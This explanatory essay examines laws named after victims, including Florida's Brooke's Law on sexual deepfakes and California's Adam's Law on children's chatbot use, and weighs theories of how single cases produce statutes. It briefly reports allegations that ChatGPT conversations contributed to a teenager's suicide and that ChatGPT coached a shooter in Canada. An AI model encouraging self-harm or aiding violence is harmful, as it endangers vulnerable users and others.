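# Laws named after people harmed by AI, and how victims and harms are selected

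## What is a law named after a victim?

A victim-named law is a statute or bill publicly known by the name of a person who suffered the harm it aims to prevent. Megan's Law, probably the most familiar, requires American police to release information about registered sex offenders when needed to protect the public. It is named after a seven-year-old girl whom a neighbour murdered in 1994. Legislatures in the United States have passed such laws since the 1990s, on subjects as varied as handgun sales and hotel telephones, and have now begun to pass them about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025, Florida enacted Brooke's Law, which covers sexual deepfakes (sexual images or videos of a real person, made or altered with AI without consent). In 2026, California enacted Adam's Law, which covers children's use of chatbots.

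*What's in a Name* (Fanarraga, 2020), a study of American federal statutes, defines an "apostrophe law" as one that carries the name of an individual who suffered a harm, addresses that harm and seeks to prevent it from happening again. The harm need not be a crime, and can be a suicide or an illness. For example, Congress named a 2008 act on childhood cancer research after Caroline Pryce Walker, who died of neuroblastoma at nine. Other writers have called such laws "victims' laws" or "tombstone laws", and no term is standard.

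Many laws with a person's name in the title fail this test. The Sherman Antitrust Act is named after a senator who sponsored it. Acts of Congress that award a Congressional Gold Medal or rename a post office have the honoree's name in the title. The defence authorisation act for 2019 is named after Senator John McCain, who arguably meets the first criterion because he had been a prisoner of war. But the act authorised a year of military spending and was not intended to prevent what had happened to him. The second criterion concerns a law's aim, so a law can meet it even if it fails to prevent any harm.

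### Short titles and popular names

An official short title is the name that a legislature writes into a statute, usually in the opening section, so that people can cite it. A popular name is what journalists, campaigners and officials call the law in practice, though librarians use the term more loosely to include official titles. The two often differ, as in Britain, where the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 is commonly known as "Martyn's Law". They can also be the same, as in the U.S. Congress' *Megan's Law* (1996), whose first section gives it no other title. The first section of the U.S. Congress' *Unborn Victims of Violence Act of 2004* (2004) allows people to cite it by that title or as "Laci and Conner's Law".

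Neither kind of name changes what the law requires, though the name may help explain how the law passed. If the first section of Megan's Law, which contains the name, were removed, the police would still owe the public the same information, because that duty is in the second section. Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. Chapter 136* shows that the editors of the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, include the short title only as a note. Adam's Law has a similar structure. In the enacted text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), one section names the new chapter and the duties on companies start after it. The same bill also amended an older section on chatbots that is outside the named chapter.

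### From the 1990s onward

Fanarraga found 47 federal laws that met the two criteria between 1990 and 2019: eight from the 1990s, 26 from the 2000s and 13 from the 2010s. The first, the Ryan White CARE Act, paid for treatment and support for people with HIV and had nothing to do with crime. Ryan White, an Indiana teenager, contracted HIV through a blood transfusion, and his school expelled him after his diagnosis. His mother fought to get him back in, and the case drew attention around the world. He died in April 1990, aged 18, and Congress passed the act that August.

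Soon most of these laws were named after victims of crime. The Brady Act of 1993, which introduced background checks on handgun buyers, was named after James Brady, the presidential press secretary shot in 1981. A 1994 law on sex-offender registers was named after Jacob Wetterling, an eleven-year-old who was kidnapped and murdered. American politicians were then turning towards harsher punishment, and they increasingly justified crime policy as a way to protect victims.

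The federal count leaves out the states, which have been at least as keen to name laws after victims. The UNC School of Government's *Laws Named After Victims*, a post on a North Carolina law blog, lists three such laws that the state's legislature enacted over three sessions up to 2011. One of them, Susie's Law, raised the penalties for cruelty to animals and honours a dog, so it falls outside a definition that requires a person. The list is based on a search of short titles only, and the post warns that it may have missed some laws. Every attempt to count these laws faces this problem, because a law with only a popular name does not appear in a list of official titles.

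### Four laws and the cases behind them

Each of these laws has a triggering case, the individual case that lawmakers cite as the reason for a bill. A bill can have a triggering case without bearing anyone's name. Counsel Stack's *34 U.S.C. § 21501* reproduces Congress's findings on Megan Kanka's case. A man who lived across the street from her home in New Jersey abducted, sexually assaulted and murdered her. He had a previous conviction for a sex offence against a child, which her family did not know about.

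EBSCO's *Megan's Law* recounts that New Jersey's legislature acted first, with a statute that covered both registering offenders and notifying the community. The federal version followed in 1996. The Wetterling Act already required states to keep registers, and the new law amended the provisions on releasing the information in them, as the Justice Department explained in the Federal Register (1997). One of the two new sentences lets states disclose the information for any purpose their own law permits. The other requires police agencies to release whatever information about a specific registered person is necessary to protect the public, but forbids them to identify that person's victim.

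The AMBER Alert, an emergency broadcast that asks the public to look out for an abducted child, is named after Amber Hagerman. She was nine and riding her bicycle in Arlington, Texas, in January 1996 when someone kidnapped and then killed her. Nobody had identified the killer when Fanarraga wrote, more than twenty years later. Her name also serves as an acronym for "America's Missing: Broadcast Emergency Response". The 2003 federal law set guidelines for a national system and minimum standards for issuing an alert, and gave the states money to develop their own systems. Congress had already passed another act in her name in 1996, which raised the penalty for repeat sexual offenders against children to life in prison.

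Laci Peterson was eight months pregnant with a son she planned to name Conner when she disappeared in California on Christmas Eve 2002. Their bodies were found the following April, and prosecutors charged her husband, Scott Peterson, with two murders. They could bring the second charge because California already treated the killing of a fetus as homicide, which federal law did not. Under a federal act passed in 2004, anyone who kills or injures a child in the womb while committing one of a long list of federal violent crimes is guilty of a separate offence. The punishment is the same as if the mother had suffered the injury, except that a court may not impose death. Prosecutors need not show that the attacker knew of the pregnancy.

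The act bars prosecution of the woman herself, and of anyone else for medical treatment or for an abortion to which she consented. Supporters of abortion rights still opposed it, as the Congressional Research Service (2007) noted. Members of Congress had been introducing nearly identical bills since 1999, before the case occurred.

The most recent of the four, the Laken Riley Act, was the first law enacted by the Congress that convened in January 2025. Laken Riley was a 22-year-old nursing student in Georgia. In November 2024 a court convicted José Antonio Ibarra, a Venezuelan who had entered the country illegally, of ten charges, including her murder, according to Senator Cornyn's office. Ibarra had earlier been cited for shoplifting, according to Wikipedia's *Laken Riley Act*, and the law seems to respond to that citation.

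The U.S. Congress' *Laken Riley Act* (2025) covers certain non-citizens whom immigration law treats as inadmissible, broadly those who entered without permission, by fraud or without valid documents. The Department of Homeland Security must detain such people if they are arrested for burglary, theft, larceny, shoplifting, assaulting a police officer, or any crime that causes death or serious injury, even without a conviction. The act also lets state attorneys general sue the federal government over lapses in enforcement, and financial harm of more than $100 is sufficient grounds. Axios' *What to know about the Laken Riley Act* (2025) reported that federal immigration officials warned the detention rule could affect 60,000 people.

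Three of these laws assume that a specific change could have prevented the original harm: the Kankas knowing about their neighbour, more people looking for Amber, or Ibarra being in custody. Laci and Conner's Law instead recognises a second victim and punishes the attacker accordingly, so it can prevent harm only through deterrence. A preventive measure may well have worked in the case that prompted the law, but it may not work in many others. The difference can be large, as with the Laken Riley Act, which detains people accused of theft in order to prevent murders.

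Most of the people named in these laws were white, but they varied in age and sex. Laci Peterson fits the common picture of a young white woman who vanishes and is later found dead. So does Dru Sjodin, 22, whose kidnapping and murder led to a national public website of sex offenders in 2006. But many of the best-known names belong to murdered children: Adam Walsh was six, Megan Kanka seven, and Amber Hagerman nine. Of the 63 people whose names Fanarraga found in federal laws, 33 were male. The oldest was Nila Lynn, 69, whom a man killed at a homeowners' association meeting because he disliked how the association had trimmed his bushes.

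### Punitive laws and safety laws

In 2013 Kari Hunt Dunn's estranged husband stabbed her to death in a hotel room. Her nine-year-old daughter tried four times to call 911 but never got through, because she did not know that the hotel's telephones required an extra 9 for an outside line. Kari's Law, which Congress enacted in 2018, addresses the failed calls rather than the punishment for domestic killings. It forbids businesses to make, sell or use multi-line telephone systems unless a caller can reach 911 directly.

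Kari's Law is a safety law, which puts duties of design, warning, reporting or care on companies or institutions. A punitive law creates or increases penalties, registration or supervision for individual offenders. Other safety laws followed accidents. Danny Keysar, 16 months old, died when a portable crib collapsed around his neck at his childcare centre. The makers had recalled the crib five years earlier, but nobody at the centre knew. The 2008 act named after him led to stricter standards for infant products and made it illegal to sell a crib that fails them. Cameron Gulbransen was two when his father reversed over him in the driveway, and the law named after him requires rear-visibility technology in new vehicles.

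Megan's Law and Laci and Conner's Law are punitive. The Laken Riley Act belongs with them because it burdens individuals, although immigration detention is not formally a punishment and the person detained may have committed no theft. The AMBER Alert law is closer to a safety law because it works through public agencies and does not increase anyone's sentence. Some laws are neither punitive nor safety laws, such as the Ryan White Act, which mainly provides money, and some are a mix of both. Fanarraga counted 14 of the 47 federal laws as dealing with criminal punishments, all of which made punishment harsher, and seven as updating regulations or standards.

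The distinction matters when people cite the record of victim-named laws to argue for or against a new one. Studies of sex-offender registers can help show whether registers work, but they provide very little evidence about crib safety and would be poor evidence about Adam's Law, which is entirely a safety law. It requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot and to submit to independent audits, and it lets a harmed child or a parent sue.

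Adam's Law regulates companion chatbots, conversational AI products that the law treats as able to sustain a human-like relationship with a user. State definitions differ. California's, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs. New York's covers systems designed to remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the product in the case Senator Steve Padilla's office describes in *A Victory for Children*, serve many tasks and are not chiefly for companionship. But California's wording may also cover virtual assistants, as the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many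 Companies*.

### Noticed cases and all cases

Lawmakers can respond only to cases they hear about. If those cases differ systematically from all the cases that occur, the resulting distortion is called a selection effect. Detecting it requires knowing the base rate, which is how often a harm occurs in the whole population.

A hypothetical product has a million users and causes 10 deaths and 1,000 cases of serious fraud each year. Newspapers report eight of the deaths and two of the frauds. A legislator who reads all ten stories reads about four deaths for every fraud, although fraud is a hundred times as common. The gap comes entirely from the chance of being reported, which is 80% for a death and 0.2% for a fraud, making a death 400 times as likely to be reported. Every story is accurate, but reading them more carefully would not help, because they leave out the other 998 frauds.

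The legislator might still be right to act on the deaths first, since a death is worse than a fraud. But the legislator can't tell from the ten stories how large either problem is, or how much a remedy would achieve across all one million users.

The law professor Ilya Somin objected to Caylee's Law, a set of state bills that followed the death of two-year-old Caylee Anthony, whose mother had not reported her missing for a month. The bills made it a crime not to report a child's disappearance within 24 hours, or a child's death within an hour. Somin worried that frightened parents would report children missing almost at once, even though most missing children soon turn up. According to the UNC School of Government's summary, he argued that such laws combine a wish to right a wrong with ignorance of how common the wrong is and what drawbacks the remedy has. He endorsed a strong presumption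 against any law named after a victim. The summary's author was unsure about that presumption, and it does look too blunt. It must also be rare for a child to be unable to call for help from a hotel telephone, but the remedy there is a change to how the telephones are set up.

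## Which AI laws are named after people who were harmed?

As of the start of December 2026, only two enacted laws about AI seem to be named after victims: Brooke's Law in Florida and Adam's Law in California. A larger group of laws was prompted by specific cases but doesn't carry a victim's name. The table lists both groups.

| Law or bill | Place | Person | Harm | Product | Status | Victim's name |
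|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooke's Law (HB 1161) | Florida | Brooke Curry | Fake nude picture, at 16 | Unidentified image tool; Snapchat | In force since June 2025 | Official |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | California | Adam Raine | Suicide, at 16 | ChatGPT | Takes effect January 2027 | Official |
| Take It Down Act | United States | Elliston Berry, Francesca Mani | Fake nude pictures, both at 14 | Image tools; Snapchat in Berry's case | Became law May 2025 | Absent |
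| Deepfake law | New Jersey | Francesca Mani | Fake nude pictures, at 14 | "Nudify" website | Became law April 2025 | Absent |
| SB 73 | Kentucky | Elijah Heacock | Suicide, at 16, after blackmail with a fake nude picture | Unidentified image tool | Became law March 2025 | Absent |
| SB 1546 | Oregon | Adam Raine | Suicide, at 16 | ChatGPT | Takes effect 2027 | Absent |
| Chatbot bill for minors | New York | Adam Raine | Suicide, at 16 | ChatGPT | Passed both houses in 2026 | Absent |
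| HB 524 | Ohio | Adam Raine | Suicide, at 16 | ChatGPT | Before a House committee in November 2025 | Absent |

None of the six unnamed measures seems to have picked up a victim's name in popular use either.

### Brooke's Law

In the summer of 2023, 16-year-old Brooke Curry discovered a fake nude picture of herself online, according to News4JAX's *‘It’s not just about me’*. State Senator Alexis Calatayud, who sponsored the Senate version of the bill, said a stranger who had mutual friends with Curry made the picture from one of Curry's Instagram photos and it spread on Snapchat, Florida Politics reported. Curry and her father both had trouble getting platforms to take the picture down, according to News4JAX's *Jacksonville lawmaker pushes bill aiming to protect victims from deepfakes* (2025).

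Sharing a sexual deepfake wilfully and maliciously had already been a felony in Florida since 2022, and a victim could sue for $10,000 or her actual losses. The Currys pressed charges, and the teenager who had made the pictures pleaded guilty, Action News Jax reported. But the guilty plea did not remove copies of the pictures. The legislature's nonpartisan staff noted in the Florida House of Representatives' *Removal of Altered Sexual Depictions Posted Without Consent* (2025) that the 2022 statute did not provide for removing a picture from a platform.

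The first section of the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to removal of altered sexual depictions posted without consent* (2025) names it Brooke's Law. The act covers websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, as well as any that publish sexual deepfakes as a regular part of their business. They had until 31 December 2025 to set up a way for victims, or people acting for them, to request the removal of sexual deepfakes. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual.

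The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of. A platform that fails to comply commits an unfair or deceptive trade practice, for which the state can seek up to $10,000 per wilful violation. A platform is not liable for removing a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1161* (2025), and Governor Ron DeSantis signed it on 10 June 2025.

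The new duty would have helped with Curry's complaint about the platforms, but it would not have undone the harm. She told Action News Jax that several people had taken screenshots and that she still didn't know who had them. A removal request to a platform would not delete those screenshots from people's phones. A cropped or re-edited version is also not an identical copy, so the victim would presumably have to find it and send a new request.

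Brooke's Law does not mention artificial intelligence. It uses the 2022 definition, which covers realistic alterations by any digital, electronic, mechanical or other means, so it includes pictures made by hand in photo-editing software. It is an AI law mainly because of the case behind it. It is a rather weak model for holding AI companies accountable, because it puts no duty on companies for making the software that produces such pictures, and most of the companies it burdens run social media or other sites for users' posts.

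Curry's father, Lenny Curry, is a former mayor of Jacksonville. The bill's House sponsor, Wyman Duggan, represented the city, and DeSantis signed the bill there at a ceremony where the local sheriff praised her. Florida Politics noted that she had lacked immediate recourse "despite her family's proximity to power". Her case illustrates the gap well, because a family with fewer connections is unlikely to have done better with the platforms. Other girls in Florida may have had the same experience and never met a legislator. Her father's position may have helped the bill, though nothing in its history proves it, and the federal law on the same subject began with a family that had no such position.

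### Laws with a case behind them but no name

On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to frantic texts from a friend. The Texas Tribune reported that a fellow student had used AI to turn ordinary photos of Berry and two friends into fake nudes, then shared them from Snapchat accounts created for the purpose. Within a day, students were sharing fake pictures of nine girls at the school. That December her mother, Anna McAdams, began contacting politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, whose office replied the following April. According to Cruz and McAdams, Snapchat did not take the accounts down until Cruz had his staff contact the company.

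Cruz called Berry "the impetus" for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to post, or threaten to post, intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years if the person shown is an adult and three if the person is a minor. Platforms had a year to create a reporting system and must remove an image within 48 hours of a report. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 409 to 2, according to CBS News. Both opponents, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, argued that it could lead to censorship.

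Berry's case triggered the act, but several other families were involved by the time President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Duffy reported for CNN that Berry and Francesca Mani, a teenager from New Jersey, attended the ceremony. The family of Elijah Heacock, a Kentucky boy who had died that February, also went to the White House for it, according to WCBE (2025). Naming the act after one person would have left the others out, which may be partly why Congress chose a title that is also an instruction to platforms.

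Florida's removal rule closely resembles the federal one. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced their bill in the summer of 2024, well before Florida's legislators voted on theirs, so Brooke Curry's case probably explains the Florida act's name better than it explains the wording. Florida's compliance deadline came less than five months before the federal one. Since the federal deadline passed, the Florida act has mostly added a second enforcer and a second set of penalties to a duty that platforms now have nationwide.

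Boys at Mani's school used a "nudify" website, which turns ordinary photos into fake nudes, on her and other girls. She thought the school's discipline was too mild and, at 14, began a campaign that drew national attention, including a feature on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Governor Phil Murphy signed the resulting New Jersey law on 2 April 2025, a few weeks before Congress acted. It allows prison terms of up to five years and fines of up to $30,000, and victims can sue for up to $1,000 per image, according to Digital Watch's *New Jersey criminalises AI-generated nude deepfakes of minors*. Digital Watch called New Jersey the first state to criminalise making and sharing such images of minors, but that seems wrong for sharing, at least, because Florida's 2022 felony covers any identifiable person.

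The Kentucky law concerns sextortion, which is threatening to release sexual images of someone unless they pay or meet another demand. Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old who lived in Glasgow, Kentucky, received a text with an AI-generated nude picture of himself and a demand for $3,000, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. He died by suicide on 28 February 2025. Two weeks later the governor signed Senate Bill 73, which makes sexual extortion a specific crime. The Louisville broadcaster WDRB reported the death and the law together, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Julie Raque Adams, told WDRB that what had happened was "the exact reason" legislators had to stay ahead of predators.

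But the bill was introduced before Heacock died. The Kentucky Legislature's *Senate Bill 73* (2025) lists its introduction on 10 January and its passage by the Senate, 38 to 0, on 12 February. The House sent it to its judiciary committee on the day Heacock died. The provision that best fits his case was also already in the bill. It allows prosecutors to bring a homicide charge if a victim dies by suicide within 90 days of the offence, and it was part of an amendment that Adams filed on 11 February.

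Legislators heard about a very different case in committee. LexingtonKY.news' *Senate committee advances ‘sextortion’ bill* reports that a lawyer testified on behalf of "Jane Doe", one of at least 25 women whom a former Louisville police detective had sexually extorted. Heacock's death may have influenced the speeches in the House, which passed the bill 94 to 0 a week later. *Beshear signs ‘sextortion’ bill, increases criminal penalties* (Crimmins, 2025) reports that Steve Riley, who represents the Glasgow area, asked members to imagine what a parent and a twin go through in such a situation. He was seemingly referring to the Heacocks. The bill was already halfway through the legislature when Heacock died, and its lead example had been a group of adult women, although someone working backwards from the news coverage would conclude that a boy's death produced the law.

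Kentucky's law is punitive, except that it also requires schools and colleges to warn students. Like Brooke's Law, it applies whether or not anyone used AI. The chatbot bills instead put duties on the companies that supply the AI, and one name recurs in the arguments for these bills.

The family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide. In November 2025 Christine Cockley, one of the two main sponsors of Ohio's House Bill 524, told a committee that his death showed why the bill was necessary. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI models that encourage users to harm themselves or others. The state attorney general could seek up to $50,000 per violation, and the money would go to the 988 suicide and crisis hotline, according to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025).

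When OPB (2026) asked what had prompted her chatbot bill, Oregon legislator Lisa Reynolds, who is also a paediatrician, mentioned what she had heard from patients and a *New York Times* story about Raine. Her bill became law and lets people harmed by a chatbot sue the company themselves. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores said lawmakers had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The New York bill would prohibit "unsafe features" for minors and leave enforcement to the attorney general.

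Legislators in four states have cited Raine's death, but only California's put Raine's name on their measure. The remedies also differ: a ban on certain models in Ohio, restrictions on features in New York, and safeguards with a right to sue in Oregon.

In Canada, the case that politicians discuss is known by its location, Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Media reports suggested that ChatGPT coached the person responsible for a shooting there, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Just after those reports, on 29 September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant new legislation or a bill his government had already proposed.

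The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill, in June. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), it would impose a duty on chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The bill does not appear to carry any victim's name. Naming a law after one person is awkward when a shooting has several victims, though legislators did so with the Brady Act.

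### Names from social media and from celebrities

More internet laws than AI laws are named after victims. Sammy's Law, a bill that three US senators introduced in March 2026, is named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died of fentanyl poisoning after a dealer approached him through social media and delivered the drugs to his home. The case did not involve AI. The bill would require large social media platforms to give outside safety software access to children's accounts, so that the software can alert parents to signs of danger, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Jon Husted, Mark Warner Lead Bill to Protect* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026).

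Sextortion laws are harder to classify. James Woods, a 17-year-old from Streetsboro, Ohio, took his own life after being sextorted. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The James T. Woods Act Fights Online Child Exploitation* describes a federal bill named after him that would criminalise sextortion and the coercion of children into harming themselves or others. Blackmailers usually trick a teenager into sending a real photo. In Heacock's case the blackmailer used a fake, so he became a victim without sending anything. AI changes who is exposed to this crime, but one statute can cover both versions, as Kentucky's does, though it isn't named after anyone. The Woods bill is best left out of a count of AI laws, although it could help victims of AI.

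Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 fails to qualify for the opposite reason. It addresses AI by protecting people against unauthorised imitations of their voices, but Elvis Presley died in 1977, decades before anyone could clone a voice with AI. The title stands for "Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security" and spells Presley's first name. AMBER is also an acronym, but Amber Hagerman suffered the harm that AMBER Alerts address.

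### One named chatbot law among thirteen

Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots on 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). None of the twelve laws seems to be known by a victim's name. Colorado's, for example, is called the Chatbot Safety Act. On 10 September California's governor signed a thirteenth, Adam's Law, which does have a victim's name. It is the state's second statute on the subject, after SB 243 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

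The proportion is even smaller for sexual deepfakes. Michigan became the 48th state with a deepfake law in August 2025, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*. Of these laws, only Brooke's Law is clearly named after a victim, and it is an amendment that came three years after Florida first legislated.

These counts could be a little low, since popular names are easy to miss and a named bill that died in its first committee would attract little notice. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, but its public list includes only those that had passed at least one chamber. Countries outside North America may also have bills named after victims. Even with a handful of additions, almost all AI legislation would still pass without a victim's name.

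Individual cases also influence laws that aren't named after anyone, so counting names misses most of their influence. Lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt the wave of state bills on chatbots and on AI in health care, 464 since 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. The link between Oregon's law and a victim is known only because someone asked the law's sponsor where the idea came from.

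Two laws are also too few to show whether naming one after a victim leads to better or worse rules for AI. They cover different harms and mostly regulate different kinds of companies. Neither has much of a record yet. Platforms have had to accept removal requests under Brooke's Law for less than a year, and most of the obligations in Adam's Law start on 1 July 2027. Senator Steve Padilla predicted in a statement from his office that Adam's Law will become a "national blueprint". He could be right about its contents, since other states can copy its audits and risk assessments without copying its name. Evidence of what happens after a legislature names a law after a victim has to come from older laws, nearly all of which are about something other than AI.

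## How does one death become a statute?

Most preventable deaths do not lead to a statute. Legislatures have limited attention and money, a shortage that *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes as a problem for local, national and global policymakers alike. Scholars have mostly used three theories to explain how a few problems lead to legislation. The theories are largely compatible, but they differ on whether a ready proposal, a striking event or a widespread belief matters most.

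### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best known of these theories in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on the earlier garbage can model, in which people in organisations often come up with solutions for their own reasons and then look for problems to attach them to. For example, an official might promote a programme because it would keep her in a job.

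Kingdon applied this to the specialists who surround a legislature, such as congressional staff, academics and analysts at interest groups. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces his description of them trying out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Most ideas fade, and the rest combine and change. He called this process "softening up". A sponsor introduces a bill, hears criticism, amends it and tries again, often for years.

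Kingdon's theory treats problems, proposals and politics as separate streams, with politics including elections and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as a short-lived opportunity to join all three. The proposal usually has to exist already, because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone could work out a solution from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon called the people who do use them policy entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

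If Kingdon is right, a victim's death mostly gives legislators a chance to pass something that had already been written, so drafts should exist from before the death, often by the same sponsor. There should also be many similar deaths that led to no law because no bill was ready or the governor was hostile.

According to a short summary by Mowl, Kingdon also found that powerful symbols and personal experiences mostly reinforced concerns policymakers already had. Oregon legislator Lisa Reynolds, who cited both her own patients and a newspaper story about Adam Raine, is a plausible example.

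### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, paid more attention to the event itself. A focusing event is a sudden disaster that makes citizens and policymakers notice a problem and often press for a solution. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Some of these disasters changed the law much more than others. Congress had been stuck for fourteen years on oil spill cleanup legislation when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. The damage was highly visible, and public outrage ended the deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of the book.

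Birkland's theory suggests that two equally well-prepared bills may fare differently after equally terrible events. A visible harm can get a stalled bill moving if few people want to defend the status quo, but it may change little if the field is already polarised. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, explains that such an event can also bring new groups into the argument by exposing a policy failure.

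A single death fits this theory awkwardly. A large oil spill is widely known within a day or so, but usually only family and friends hear about one person's death. A prosecutor, a lawyer, a reporter or the family may later publicize it, which can take months. For many victim-named laws, the focusing event is therefore the publicity rather than the death. This matters when checking dates, because a legislator can't have responded in May to a death first reported in August.

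### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from what psychologists call the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. This shortcut often works well enough, but it misleads people when some harms are much easier to recall than others.

Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a law professor, argued that this shortcut becomes more powerful when people influence one another. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold, which makes the belief look better supported to the next person. In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief in public, whatever they think privately, to win approval or avoid criticism. An availability cascade combines the two, usually after a memorable event. Kuran and Sunstein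 use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, officials, journalists or companies who deliberately try to start one.

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, then covered it and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. A neighbourhood grew up around the site. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several years of heavy rain and snow, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears about their health.

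Early in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in some basements but did not consider them a threat. That summer a resident, Lois Gibbs, began going door to door to organise protests. She and her neighbours later decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, partly to stay in the news.

The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to have the state pay to move 239 families. Scientists soon warned that people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming health data risked being accused of helping a cover-up. In May 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion on waste sites over five years, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein cite several follow-up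 studies that found no abnormal health trends among residents. They conclude that nobody had proved Love Canal ever posed a significant risk.

The cascade theory predicts that, in a harmful cascade, people's estimates of a risk rise faster than the evidence does, doubters fall silent, and later corrections make little difference. Kingdon's and Birkland's theories don require any of this, since a policy window can open for a problem that everyone has measured correctly. Testing the prediction requires a base rate and a way to learn what people privately think, both of which are hard to get.

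Kuran and Sunstein did not think every cascade is harmful. Their examples include both the enforcement of Megan's Law and the struggle for black civil rights, and they accept that such campaigns often force a debate on neglected problems. So showing that a cascade helped pass a law does not show that the law is bad.

Love Canal also fits Kingdon's theory fairly well. The EPA was already drafting an ambitious law on contamination before the publicity of 1978, and the publicity got it passed. A cascade and a policy window can easily explain the same events, so the dates of the drafts are useful for telling them apart.

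### Why Congress uses victims' names

Fanarraga studied 47 federal laws and compared three explanations for why legislators put victims' names on them. She built the sample from a Yale law library's database of statute names, an earlier list by two criminologists, and Google searches over most of 2019. She left out state laws because she wanted cases that had drawn national attention.

The most charitable explanation is that legislators want to honour the victim. They respond to the family's campaign with a sincere attempt to stop the harm from happening again. Fanarraga calls the second explanation "exploitative". Legislators already want a policy and attach a famous case to it to get it passed, whether or not the case inspired the text. This is close to Kingdon's theory. The third explanation is pure symbolism, in which legislators want to placate the public and know that the law will do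 very little. For instance, they might order an agency to solve a problem without giving the agency any money.

Fanarraga recorded each law's purpose, who sponsored it, when it was introduced and passed, and when the victim's name first appeared in a bill. She also searched for earlier bills with much the same content but without the victim's name. For each of the 63 victims, she searched news coverage for signs that the victim or the family had campaigned for legislation, and coded the result as yes or no. She then judged which of the three explanations best fit the evidence overall, without scoring every law against them.

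She found campaigning by the victim or relatives in 45 of the 63 cases. All four victims with more than one law had families who campaigned. The most famous of these victims is Adam Walsh, whose father later created the television programme *America's Most Wanted*. But 26 of the 47 laws began as bills without the victim's name, and in three cases the first version was introduced before the victim was harmed.

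One of the three is Laci and Conner's Law. The bill had failed six times without the names. Shortly after Scott Peterson's arrest, 92 Republicans and five Democrats introduced a version with the names, and it became law within a year.

Another law is named after Ryan Haight, who died of an overdose in 2001, at 18, after buying a prescription painkiller from an online pharmacy. A member of Congress had introduced a bill in 1999 to regulate online pharmacies. Several more attempts failed, including some that carried Haight's name, before Congress passed the law in 2008.

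The third followed the killing of Eric Williams, a federal prison officer, in 2013. Two earlier bills had proposed a pilot programme to give officers pepper spray. The bill named after him passed at the first attempt, but its text had also changed. It required the spray for certain staff straight away instead of proposing a pilot.

Fanarraga found few laws written in a hurry, despite expecting to find them. Megan Kanka's name was in a bill 13 days after her murder, but the average gap between the harm and the first bill with the victim's name was 4.9 years. Excluding Emmett Till, who was murdered in 1955 and had no law until 2008, the average was 3.7 years. The final bills then took an average of 286 days to pass, compared with 213 days for all federal laws over roughly the same period.

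Fanarraga concluded that most of these laws fit the exploitative explanation. She thought a few were at least partly symbolic, such as a 2007 act on suicide among veterans that ordered a comprehensive programme but authorised no money for it. The laws on medical research and victims' rights best fit the honouring explanation.

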